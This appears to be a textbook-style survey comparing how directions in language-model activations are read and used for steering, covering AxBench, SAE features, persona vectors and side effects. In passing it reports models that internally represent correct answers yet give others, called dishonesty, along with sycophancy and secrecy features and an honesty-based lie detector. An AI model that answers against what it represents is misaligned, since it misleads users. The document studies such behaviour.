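Makelov and colleagues found a real case of this illusion when a model completes the sentence about Mary, John and the drink. They optimized a direction in one MLP layer for its effect on the output. The direction seemed to encode the position of the names, although earlier work had found that this layer contributed almost nothing to the task. They consider directions in the residual stream less prone to the illusion, and found one there that held up under further checks. Other researchers dispute their explanation that the illusion involves dormant pathways.

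A large effect on the output is therefore weak evidence that the model uses a direction. *Whose Effect Is It?* (Tanyel and Ayvaz, 2026) compares the effect of patching a direction with that of copying the whole activation. For small changes, the effects of perpendicular parts add up to the effect of the whole. In our example, patching along v raises the second entry by 2 and patching perpendicular to v lowers it by 2, so the total effect is zero.

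In one test by Tanyel and Ayvaz, Qwen2.5-0.5B judged movie reviews. Patching one trained direction in its final activation moved the answer three times as far as replacing the entire review. Most of the excess disappeared when they trained directions to match the effect of replacing the whole input, instead of rewarding larger effects. Steering vectors call for at least as much caution, since researchers can make the effect larger just by raising the coefficient.

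### Four tests of a direction

Zou and colleagues sort the possible experiments into four types, and recommend combining them.

| Test | What researchers do | What success supports |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation | Predict the concept from projections, including on unfamiliar kinds of text | The direction tracks the concept |
| Manipulation | Strengthen or suppress activity along the direction, and compare with no intervention | The direction can cause the behaviour |
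| Termination | Remove the activity and measure the loss of performance | The model needs the direction |
| Recovery | Remove the concept completely, then restore only this activity | The direction is sufficient |

They compare termination to lesion studies in neuroscience, and recovery to rescue experiments in genetics, where researchers disable a gene and then put it back.

They compared directions for pleasantness in LLaMA-2-Chat 13B using the first three tests. For correlation, they checked how often the more pleasant of two scenarios scored higher along a direction. For manipulation, they cut 250 scenarios off midway and had the model write 40 more tokens, once with the direction added and once with it subtracted. They then used a sentiment classifier to check whether the continuation with the direction added was more positive. For termination, they removed the direction and measured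 the drop in accuracy.

The logistic probe did best on the correlation test, so a researcher who had run only that test would have chosen it, but it failed the manipulation test. The difference between "Love" and "Hate" failed only the termination test.

None of these tests is conclusive alone. The manipulation test counted any difference in sentiment, however small. Our diagonal direction v would pass both the correlation and manipulation tests. A direction can also fail the termination test because the model has another way to represent the same concept.

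### TruthfulQA in 2023

Zou and colleagues used TruthfulQA in both reading and control experiments. The models are now old, but the results show how the two differ. The table gives the percentage of questions that each size of LLaMA-2-Chat got right.

| Method | Purpose | 7B | 13B | 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choose the most probable answer | Baseline | 31.0 | 35.9 | 29.9 |
| Ask the model how truthful each answer is | Baseline | 32.2 | 50.3 | 59.2 |
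| Choose the answer with the highest projection | Reading | 55.0–58.9 | 49.6–54.2 | 65.9–69.8 |
| Add a variant of the ActAdd vector | Control | 33.7 | 38.8 | Not reported |
| Add a fixed reading vector | Control | 34.1 | 42.4 | Not reported |
| Train adapters with LoRRA | Control | 42.3 | 47.5 | Not reported |
| Add contrast vectors | Control | 47.9 | 54.0 | Not reported |

In the reading experiments, Zou and colleagues found the truthfulness direction with three different sets of examples, one with only ten questions and answers. All three sets worked about equally well. The researchers concluded that the models often represented the correct answer internally but gave a different one, which they described as dishonesty.

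That conclusion seems too strong. The usual score measures which answer is most probable as text, and common misconceptions appear often in text. Asking the 70-billion-parameter model to rate each answer's truthfulness raised its accuracy from 29.9% to 59.2% without any access to its activations, so most of that model's improvement may come from the change of question. The 7-billion-parameter model gained almost nothing from being asked, so reading its activations made a much larger difference.

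In the control experiments, the researchers changed the model and again chose its most probable answer. The fixed reading vector raised the smallest model's accuracy by only 3.1 points, while reading had raised it by at least 24. These gains came from different vectors, because the researchers took the control vectors from a general set of instructions to avoid leaking information about the test. The results therefore show that both reading and control can improve the score, but not how well any single vector does both.

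### Readable concepts that don't steer

*Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering* (Liu, 2026) tests this more directly. It studies medical questions that a model usually gets right but sometimes gets wrong after a long chain of reasoning, an error Liu calls "overthinking". A probe on Llama 3.1 8B distinguished these errors from others with 71.6% accuracy. Liu then tried 29 versions of steering on 1,273 questions, and none improved the model's answers. The same code did change how often the model refused requests, so a programming error is unlikely.

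The probe was only a little better than always guessing the more common type of error, which would have been right 66.7% of the time. This weak signal may partly explain why steering failed. But Liu also found that the overthinking direction mostly overlapped with a general direction separating correct from incorrect answers. Erasing it with LEACE lowered the model's accuracy by 3.6 points, whereas ten random erasures had almost no effect on average. The direction therefore seems to affect the model's answers, but the model probably relies on it for other things too, so pushing along it does as much harm as good.

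A reading can still be useful when control fails. Liu trained another probe to predict whether an answer was correct, so that the system could decline to answer when the probe's score was low. On new questions, the probe gave a random correct answer a higher score than a random incorrect one 61% of the time, compared with at most 57% for the five other measures of uncertainty.

A concept can also be readable at layers where steering has no effect. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (Billa, 2026) tested simple completions, such as "Paris is the capital of". A logistic probe on Gemma 2 2B was more than 93% accurate at every layer, but steering at early layers did not change the probability of the target word.

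The logit lens was a better predictor of steering success than the probe. This technique converts an activation from a middle layer into token probabilities, as if it had come from the last layer. Across 24 pairs of contrasting concepts and five models, steering worked best for concepts where the logit lens gave the right answer at some layer, with rank correlations between 0.86 and 0.91. Concepts that scored zero on both measures inflate these figures, and without them the correlation was about 0.5 in two of the smaller models. In one demonstration, adding a "Paris" vector at layer 22 made Gemma place Big Ben in Paris, while adding one at layer 13, the middle of the model, had no effect.

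### Steering without a readable answer

Nadaf (2026), in *Steerable but Not Decodable*, expected steering to fail wherever the logit lens failed, but found the opposite. To make the steering vectors, called function vectors, Nadaf averaged the activations on prompts with worked examples of a task, such as giving a word's antonym, and subtracted the average on prompts without examples. Nadaf then added the difference to the activations on new prompts.

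The study tested 12 tasks on six models, for 72 combinations. In ten of them, steering worked although the logit lens couldn't find the answer at any layer. In only three, the logit lens found the answer but steering failed. Either method counted as successful if it reached 10% accuracy, which is a low threshold. A more flexible, non-linear probe found the answer in five of the ten cases, so the information was there in a form that the logit lens missed.

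These function vectors worked best at layers 2 to 8, whereas the logit lens usually found answers only at layers 28 to 32. This seems to contradict Billa's advice to steer where the logit lens works, probably because Billa's vectors push the model towards a particular answer, while function vectors act more like an instruction that later layers carry out. Nadaf's finding that even very effective function vectors don't correspond to sensible lists of output words supports this explanation.

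Nadaf tested whether the answer was readable before steering, but not whether a projection on the function vector could identify the task. The ten cases therefore don't show that function vectors are useless for reading.

### Features that respond and features that produce

SAE features have the same problem, because researchers usually choose them by looking at the texts that activate them. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (Arad, Mueller and Belinkov, 2025) distinguishes input features, which respond to a concept in the text, from output features, which make the model produce that concept. The paper measures both roles in Gemma 2.

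Applying the logit lens to a feature's decoder direction gives a list of the 20 tokens the feature most promotes. The input score is computed on texts in which the feature is strongly active. It is the share of the most strongly activating tokens in those texts that also appear in the list.

For the output score, they amplify the feature while the model reads the neutral prompt "In my experience,". They take the highest-ranked token from the list and calculate

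P = (1 − r / V) × p

where r is the token's rank among all possible next tokens, p is its probability, and V is the size of the vocabulary. The output score is P with the feature amplified minus P without it. If amplification raises "hair" from a negligible probability to 0.8 and puts it near the top of the ranking, the score is about 0.8.

One feature responded to the word "primary" and had an input score of 0.82, but its output score was almost zero. Amplifying it did nothing useful, and at high strength the model repeated "school", as if continuing from "primary". Another feature had an input score of zero and an output score of 0.81. Amplifying it by the right amount made the model write fluently about a girl's hair.

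Features in the first half of the model mostly had high input scores, and those in the last third mostly had high output scores. Few features scored high on both, and those that did often made the model write words that go with the concept instead of naming it. For example, a feature for "contact" made the model write "lenses".

Selecting features by output score improved steering. With a threshold of 0.9, each generated text contained an average of 1.1–1.4 listed tokens, compared with 0.5–0.6 with no selection. Selecting the same number of features at random made no significant difference. This test is somewhat circular, because the output score and the measure of success use the same list of tokens.

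*AxBench* is a more independent test, since it scores text on whether it includes the concept, reads fluently and follows the instructions. Arad and colleagues report a two- to threefold improvement over the benchmark's original SAE results. At layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, the score rose from 0.191 to 0.546. But their own run without selection scored 0.293, so selection raised the score by a factor of about 1.9. At layer 31, selection raised it from 0.387 to 0.470, a factor of only 1.2. Selection also appears to drop the concepts whose features fail the threshold, which may leave an easier set.

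### What a feature's label describes

Researchers often check an SAE label by steering with the feature once, at a typical strength. *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* shows how this can mislead. One feature in Qwen3-1.7B had the label "AI self-disclaimer", because it was most active on sentences such as "I don't have personal thoughts or emotions". The researchers asked the model about its identity while adding different multiples of the feature's direction.

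| Strength | −1000 | −500 | 0 | 500 | 1000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Responses with a disclaimer | 3.1% | 72.9% | 87.5% | 34.4% | 0% |

Adding more of the feature reduced the number of disclaimers, which the label would not lead us to expect. At a strength of 500, the model instead began to write in a contemplative voice, describing itself as "deep in contemplation and introspection". The label therefore describes the texts that activate the feature, but not the effect of adding the feature at every strength.

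Strong steering also damaged Qwen's text, which weakens this evidence. Only 12 of the 96 responses at a strength of 500 passed a check for repetition and varied vocabulary, compared with 89 without steering. Steering with a similar feature in Gemma 2 2B left most of the text coherent. Subtracting 200 times the feature's direction reduced the share of responses with disclaimers from 97.2% to 61.1% and raised the share written as "we" from 5.6% to 100%. We would expect fewer disclaimers after subtracting a disclaimer feature, but we could not have predicted the change to "we" from its label. A search through the 50 top-ranked Qwen features found no other coherent switch, although strengths high enough to change the style usually damaged the text too.

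The study also shows why removing one feature may not reveal what it does. Subtracting any one of three Qwen features at a strength of 500 left a recipe for tomato soup intact. When the researchers subtracted all three together, 7 of 72 responses to a mixture of prompts contained meaningless codes in place of content. Such codes appeared in none of 360 responses with other groups of three features, and in 6 of 2,400 with random directions that distorted the activations by a similar amount. They also appeared in 1 of 90 responses when the researchers pushed one of the original features about as far on its own, so the difference between one feature and three is less certain.

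### Persona vectors

Some vectors are useful for both reading a concept and controlling behaviour. Chen and colleagues introduced persona vectors, which represent character traits, in a 2025 paper of the same name. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes a persona vector as the difference between the means of two groups of activations, which software can collect automatically from a written description of the trait.

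Developers can monitor a trait by projecting the model's activations onto the vector, much as researchers track drift along the Assistant Axis. They can steer the model by adding the vector, or by subtracting it if fine-tuning has introduced an unwanted trait. They can also screen training data by comparing the average projection of a dataset's responses with that of the model's own responses to the same prompts. If the averages are 4.6 and 2.6 respectively, training on the dataset would probably strengthen the trait, so a developer could inspect or remove the responses with the highest projections.

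Monitoring and screening are both forms of reading, but screening also involves predicting the effects of training. A vector could accurately identify a trait in existing text and still poorly predict what a model will learn from that text. Monitoring can also produce false alarms. Zou and colleagues used an honesty direction to build a lie detector, which detected with over 90% accuracy whether they had instructed a model to be honest or dishonest. But the detector also responded when the model merely discussed the consequences of lying.

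Making a persona vector usually requires a model that can express the trait. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) tried to extract vectors from 17 stages in the training of a 7-billion-parameter OLMo 3 model, using 100 generated responses for each persona. At some stages this was impossible because the responses were incoherent or didn't show the persona. *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (2026) found that when the standard procedure couldn't extract a direction from a finished model, a direction from a related fine-tuned model could work instead.

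The second study uses steering mainly for interpretation, to learn how training has organized a model's behaviour. It treats persona vectors as more useful for showing which traits the model expresses readily or resists than for setting the strength of each trait.

### The four terms by purpose

The original definition of representation engineering covers both reading concepts and controlling behaviour. Wehner and colleagues restrict the term to control, but note that steering can also test whether a representation affects the output as expected.

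Activation engineering and activation steering both refer to controlling a model's behaviour. A monitor that only computes projections on a persona vector does neither, even if someone else uses the same vector to steer. Researchers who steer a model to test a direction are still using activation steering.

Feature clamping can be used to control a model's behaviour or to test what a feature represents. O'Brien and colleagues clamped a refusal feature to make Phi-3 Mini safer, while Templeton and colleagues clamped the code error feature to check what it represented. The calculation can be identical, but success is judged differently. Clamping for control has to produce the desired behaviour without too much damage to the rest of the output. When the aim is to test an interpretation, researchers look for the particular effect they would expect from the feature's label, and a surprising result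 can be just as informative.

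## What comparative tests show

Researchers who steer a model choose where the vector comes from and how to apply it. To measure the effect of one choice, they have to hold the other fixed. If clamping an SAE feature works better than adding a difference-in-means vector, the reason could be the direction or the clamp.

### AxBench and the source of the vector

*AxBench* comes close to a clean test of how the source of a direction matters. It uses 500 concepts from the labels of published SAE features, and two layers each of the 2- and 9-billion-parameter chat versions of Gemma 2. For each concept, GPT-4o-mini wrote 72 responses that contain it, and Gemma supplied 72 ordinary responses. Most of the methods compute or train a direction from these 144 examples. The SAEs were already trained, so each concept gets the feature whose label it came from.

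The detection test uses new texts, including difficult ones that contain a related word in a different sense. The score is the chance that a random text with the concept gets a higher reading than a random text without it, so guessing scores 0.5.

In the steering test, the model responds to ten ordinary instructions per concept. The researchers use five of them to choose among 14 strengths and the other five to measure the result. GPT-4o-mini rates each response 0, 1 or 2 for including the concept (c), following the instruction (i) and fluency (f), and the overall score is the harmonic mean

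3 / (1/c + 1/i + 1/f)

or zero if any rating is zero. Two responses from later tests by Jørgensen and Hansen show how this works. Asked how to say "good evening" in French, a model steered with an alcohol feature answered correctly and then advised the user to drink responsibly. Its ratings were 2, 2 and 1, which give 1.5. A model steered with a China feature was asked what to see in Montgomery, Alabama, and described Beijing. It got 2 for the concept but 0 for the instruction, so it scored 0.

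The table gives averages over the four layers.

| Method | Detection | Steering |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| Higher-rank representation finetuning | Not tested | 0.741 |
| Full fine-tuning (smaller model, 20 concepts) | Not tested | 0.676 |
| Low-rank adapters | Not tested | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference in means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| SAE feature, matched by label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
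| SAE feature, chosen with the training examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Linear artificial tomography (LAT) | 0.712 | 0.127 |
| Principal component analysis (PCA) | 0.652 | 0.105 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Vector trained on the language modelling loss | 0.912 | 0.026 |

Prompting scored highest on steering, with a wider lead on the larger model. It scored about 0.71 on the smaller Gemma and 1.07 on the larger one. ReFT-r1, which trains one vector for both detection and steering, came close to prompting at layer 10 of the smaller model (0.633 against 0.698) but scored far below it on the larger one.

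ReFT-r1 and every method below it in the table add one vector at the same layer, with a strength chosen separately for each concept. They differ only in where the vector comes from, yet ReFT-r1 scored more than five times as high as the probe. The probe was one of the three best methods for detection, with no statistically significant difference among the three, but it was one of the worst for steering. We would expect this from the worked example, where the direction that classified texts best was not the best one to add.

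The detection scores are less impressive than they look, because a classifier that only counted the words in each text scored 0.914 without using any activations. Many of the concepts must therefore be easy to recognize from vocabulary alone.

The low scores for PCA and LAT also depend on how the researchers set up the two methods. They ran PCA on the positive examples alone, after subtracting the average, so it could find only the main way those examples differ from each other. For LAT, they paired texts at random without using the labels. Both methods might have done better with labelled pairs.

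Difference in means clearly outscored SAE features at layer 10 of the smaller model (0.297 against 0.177), but only slightly at layer 31 of the larger one (0.158 against 0.140). The labels may account for some of this lead. If a label describes its feature badly, the feature is tested on a concept it doesn't represent, while the other methods learn the concept from examples written to match the label. The researchers acknowledge that the labels, which language models wrote, often describe particular tokens and miss more abstract meanings. Using the training examples to choose a different feature raised the detection score from 0.695 to 0.917 but did not improve steering.

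### The same features, added or clamped

*AxBench* also tested clamping in place of addition, using the same SAE features, layers and concepts. The average steering score fell from 0.165 to 0.088. That drop is about as large as the gap between the difference in means and the SAE features, so on these figures the operation matters as much as the choice between those two sources. The score fell from 0.177 to 0.063 at layer 10 of the smaller model, but only from 0.140 to 0.120 at layer 31 of the larger one.

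A gap this large is odd, because clamping an inactive feature to a given value adds the same vector as ordinary addition at that strength. The researchers also noticed that weak clamps affected the text much as strong ones did, although a weak clamp on an inactive feature should change almost nothing. Their clamping formula may explain both results, because it leaves out the encoder's constant and the step that sets inactive features to zero. If their code also leaves these out, an inactive feature can have a value far from zero, and even a weak clamp then shifts the activation a long way. In that case, the experiment would be poor evidence about clamping as Templeton and colleagues practise it.

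### Better features and better labels

Arad and colleagues improved on the benchmark's SAE scores by selecting features for their effect on the output. Jørgensen and Hansen instead took new labels from Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer forums where users tag posts with topics such as "baseball".

1. Run Gemma 2 9B on posts from a forum, and record the share of tokens in each post on which each feature is active.
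2. Treat each feature as a detector that predicts a tag whenever this share passes a threshold.
3. Score every pairing of a feature with a tag. The score is high only if the feature detects most posts with the tag and few without it.
4. Discard tags with fewer than 50 posts and features with very little effect on the output, and keep the 50 best pairs.

They then clamped each selected feature at 20 values between 100 and 575, and chose each feature's best value using responses that did not count toward the score.

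On several of the 11 forums, the average steering score was about the same as that of the low-rank adapters in *AxBench*, roughly 0.6 on this model. In *AxBench*, SAE features scored 0.191 and 0.140 on the same model, and differences in means scored 0.322 and 0.158. The later paper's subtitle accordingly states that SAEs "can outperform simple baselines", although they still did worse than prompting.

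This test changed the features, labels, operation and layers at once, so we can't tell from the improvement alone which change mattered. As a control, Jørgensen and Hansen tested 100 random features with their original labels. The scores were similar to the benchmark's, which suggests that clamping and a more careful choice of strength were not the main cause of the improvement. The features they had selected also steered better than random ones when both kept their original labels, so the choice of feature seems to matter independently of the new labels. Filtering features by their effect on the output helped only modestly, and using sparser SAEs made little difference.

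They also cite the choice of strength as a difference between the two studies, writing that the benchmark used one value for all features. According to its own description, the benchmark selected the strength independently for every concept, so this difference is probably smaller than they suggest.

The comparison with low-rank adapters is weaker than it appears, because Jørgensen and Hansen used new, simpler concept labels but compared their results with the adapters' score on the old ones. A model can work "baseball" into an answer more easily than "error messages related to system calls and file operations", one of the labels in the benchmark's larger collection. Prompting scored higher with the new labels, and low-rank adapters might have too. Jørgensen and Hansen's procedure also keeps only concepts for which it finds a good feature, so someone who needs a particular concept can't rely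 on finding a good feature for it. They did not manage to steer Llama 3.1 8B well with published SAEs.

The judge may have scored some outputs too low. A feature labelled "training" made the model draw a house out of the word "hypertrophy", which means the growth of muscle through exercise, and the judge gave the output 0 for the concept. Even so, Jørgensen and Hansen don't recommend steering with SAE features in products. They describe it as controlled damage to the model and think it is mainly useful for checking what a feature represents.

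### SAE features against activation differences

Xie (2025), in *A Comparative Analysis of Sparse Autoencoder and Activation Difference*, compared two ways of making a steering vector from the same pairs of prompts. One prompt in each pair contained an instruction or worked examples, and the other did not. The first vector was the average difference between their activations. For the second, Xie listed the SAE features most active at the last token of each prompt, removed those on both lists, and used the direction of one remaining feature.

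Xie added both kinds of vector, so they differed mainly in their source, although Xie tuned their strengths separately. For mathematics, Xie also used a strength that faded over the first eight or nine tokens, because steering along the SAE feature at a constant strength could make the model keep repeating "Since".

The table shows the percentage of correct responses when the model received neither the instruction nor the worked examples. SVAMP and GSM8K are collections of school mathematics problems. For both, a response counts as correct if the right number appears anywhere in it.

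| Task | Model | Activation difference | Best SAE feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write in JSON, a data format | Gemma 2 9B, chat version | 97.6 | 43.9 |
| Write in lower case | Gemma 2 9B, chat version | 95.6 | 92.2 |
| Write in capitals | Gemma 2 9B, chat version | 65.5 | 81.6 |
| GSM8K | Gemma 2 2B | 13.0 | 18.9 |
| GSM8K | Gemma 2 9B | 58.7 | 52.2 |
| SVAMP | Gemma 2 9B | 56.0 | 70.8 |

Neither source was consistently better. The two were about equal at making the model answer in one of ten languages, and Xie found no SAE feature for including a particular word. The labels were a poor guide here as well, since the feature that worked best for capitals had a label about rules and conditions in user agreements.

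Xie concludes that SAE features are better for mathematics, but the results probably depend more on the first word each vector produced. The activation difference made the 9-billion-parameter model begin its answers with "First". Starting the answer with that word, without steering, gave 58.2% on GSM8K and 57.4% on SVAMP, close to the activation difference's scores. Starting with "to" gave 51.6% and 68.3%, close to the SAE feature's scores. Including eight worked examples in the prompt gave higher scores than any of these methods, at 69.7% and 80.6%.

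### When there are only a few examples

Templeton and colleagues reported a result that seems to contradict the benchmark. They took seven cases in which clamping a feature had changed Claude 3 Sonnet's behaviour as intended, and in which one or two texts had been enough to find the feature. They used the same texts, supplying suitable negative examples where there were none, to compute a difference in means at the last token. They then added multiples of this difference, adjusting the strength by hand.

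The difference vectors worked about as well as the features in two cases, gender bias and agreement. They failed in the other five, which concerned secrecy, sycophancy, errors in code, self-improving AI and making methamphetamine. The researchers also looked at the texts with the largest projections onto directions computed this way, but could not interpret any of the directions from them.

This comparison changed both the source and the operation, since the team clamped the features and added the vectors. It also favored the features, because all seven cases were ones where the feature had already succeeded, so the difference vectors could at best match them. The researchers call the comparison qualitative and expect that, with more data, other methods may work as well as features or better.

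The amount of data could explain why the two results disagree. In the worked example, the true difference between the classes was (2, 1), and a single unmatched pair had typical errors of 2.8 and 1.4 on the two axes. With 72 texts in each class, as in *AxBench*, the errors shrink to about 0.33 and 0.17. A difference vector computed from one or two examples can therefore be mostly noise, while one computed from 144 is close to the true direction. An SAE feature avoids this problem because the examples are only used to choose among directions the SAE has already learned.

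Later evidence suggests that this explanation is incomplete. In *Does Steering Break Your Model?*, Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) measured how much of each method's full effect remained with smaller training sets. In Gemma 2 9B, the difference in means kept a relatively large part of its effect with only a few examples, while ReFT-r1 and low-rank adapters needed more. Their pairs were closely matched, with both responses answering the same instruction, which reduces noise. The concepts also differed, and a tendency such as secrecy is probably harder to capture in two short texts than a topic. To settle the question, someone would have to add both kinds of vector to one model, for the same concepts, and vary only the number of examples.

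### Side effects of feature steering

Anthropic's *Evaluating feature steering* (2024) tested whether SAE features could reduce social bias in Claude 3 Sonnet without harming the model in other ways. It used only one source of directions and one operation, so it can't rank sources or operations, but it measured side effects more systematically than earlier demonstrations had. The researchers chose 29 features related to bias and politics and steered each at strengths from −20 to 20. The post describes the operation as adding a constant along the feature's direction, but the earlier paper it cites for details describes clamping.

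Steering strengths between −5 and 5 had relatively little effect on accuracy in two tests of knowledge. Accuracy fell sharply outside this range, which was the same for all 29 features. If these strengths are multiples of a feature's maximum activation, as in the earlier paper, then the clamp of 10 that made Claude describe itself as the Golden Gate Bridge was well outside that range.

Even within the range, changing a feature often affected answers on other topics. Raising a feature for awareness of gender bias from −5 to 5 increased the gender bias score by 10%, perhaps because it made the model focus on the subject, and increased the age bias score by 13%. A feature for opposition to abortion increased anti-abortion answers by 50%, but it also increased anti-immigration answers by 21.6%. A feature specifically about immigration increased anti-immigration answers by only 3.9%.

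A feature for considering multiple perspectives gave the most encouraging result. At a strength of 5, it reduced the age bias score by 17% and the disability bias score by 7%, while accuracy on the bias questions held steady. In a small additional experiment, Anthropic found that prompts had side effects comparable to those of features, so these effects may come partly from how the model associates the subjects, not only from steering.

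### When steering vectors fail

A steering vector can work on average and still fail on many individual questions. Braun measured how steering changed Llama 2 7B Chat's preference between two answers, on 500 test questions for each of 36 behaviours. Braun defined unreliability as the share of questions on which the vector pushed the model towards the wrong answer. Braun computed every vector with Contrastive Activation Addition and always added it at layer 13.

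Steering was more reliable for behaviours where the difference within each training pair pointed in nearly the same direction as the average difference. For example, if two pairs both have the difference (2, 1), their average is (2, 1), and each has a cosine of 1 with it. If two other pairs have the differences (2, 4) and (2, −2), their average is also (2, 1), but their cosines with it are only 0.8 and 0.32. Adding (2, 1) makes exactly the right change for the first two pairs, but for the other two it is off by 3 on the second axis, in opposite directions. Because the average is the same in both cases, a researcher has to check the individual differences to tell them apart.

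Braun also tested seven ways of writing the training prompts. The resulting vectors pointed in noticeably different directions but performed about equally well, and a behaviour that was hard to steer with one type of prompt tended to be hard to steer with the others. Braun argues that some behaviours are hard to steer because the model doesn't represent them along a single direction, so no fixed vector can control them reliably.

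### Steering compared with prompting, side effects included

The 2025 benchmark checked for side effects only by measuring fluency and relevance to the instruction. In October 2026, Yang and colleagues added tests of knowledge, mathematics, language understanding, truthfulness, social bias, refusals and resistance to jailbreaks. They compared 23 methods on the same 500 concepts and the same two Gemma 2 models, and applied single-layer methods at layer 20.

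Any activation steering method that expressed the concept more strongly than prompting also caused more side effects on average. For most methods with an adjustable strength, concept expression and side effects rose together. Methods that train their interventions generally balanced the two better than those that compute a vector directly from activations or take one from an SAE.

The researchers also gave the smaller model instructions in Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish, after preparing the methods in English. The next table shows how the two ratings, each from 0 to 2, changed for some of the methods. A-PSR adds a trained vector at every layer, scaled according to the activation. RePS trains its vector on pairs of preferred and rejected responses.

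| Method | Concept gained, English | Concept gained, other languages | Relevance lost, English | Relevance lost, other languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.96 | 1.03 | 0.11 | 0.20 |
| A-PSR | 1.31 | 1.34 | 0.48 | 0.58 |
| RePS | 0.92 | 0.89 | 0.48 | 0.82 |
| Vector trained on the language modelling loss | 0.71 | 0.68 | 0.54 | 0.77 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.68 | 0.67 | 0.32 | 0.56 |
| Difference in means | 0.31 | 0.31 | 0.27 | 0.61 |

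The vectors promoted their concepts almost as strongly in the other languages, but the model's answers were less relevant to the question. Checking only for the concept would not have revealed this.

Both the source and the operation vary across the 23 methods. Some methods rotate the activation instead of adding to it, and others change the strength from token to token, so the overall ranking can't show which choice matters more. The methods in the last four rows of the table are easier to compare because each adds one vector at the same layer. Among them, the trained vectors promoted the concept at least twice as strongly as the difference in means. They also made the answers less relevant in English, but in the other languages ReFT-r1 reduced relevance slightly less than the difference in means did. SAE features don't appear in the main table of results by language, which omits methods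 whose combined score rose by less than 0.1 in English.

The results for the vector trained on the language modelling loss are a reason to treat all these rankings with caution. In *AxBench* it scored 0.001 at this layer of this model, the lowest result in the benchmark. Yang and colleagues used the same concepts but new training responses, and the same kind of vector raised the combined score by at least 0.1. Both studies used the same names for the source and the operation, so the difference must have come from the training data or implementation details.
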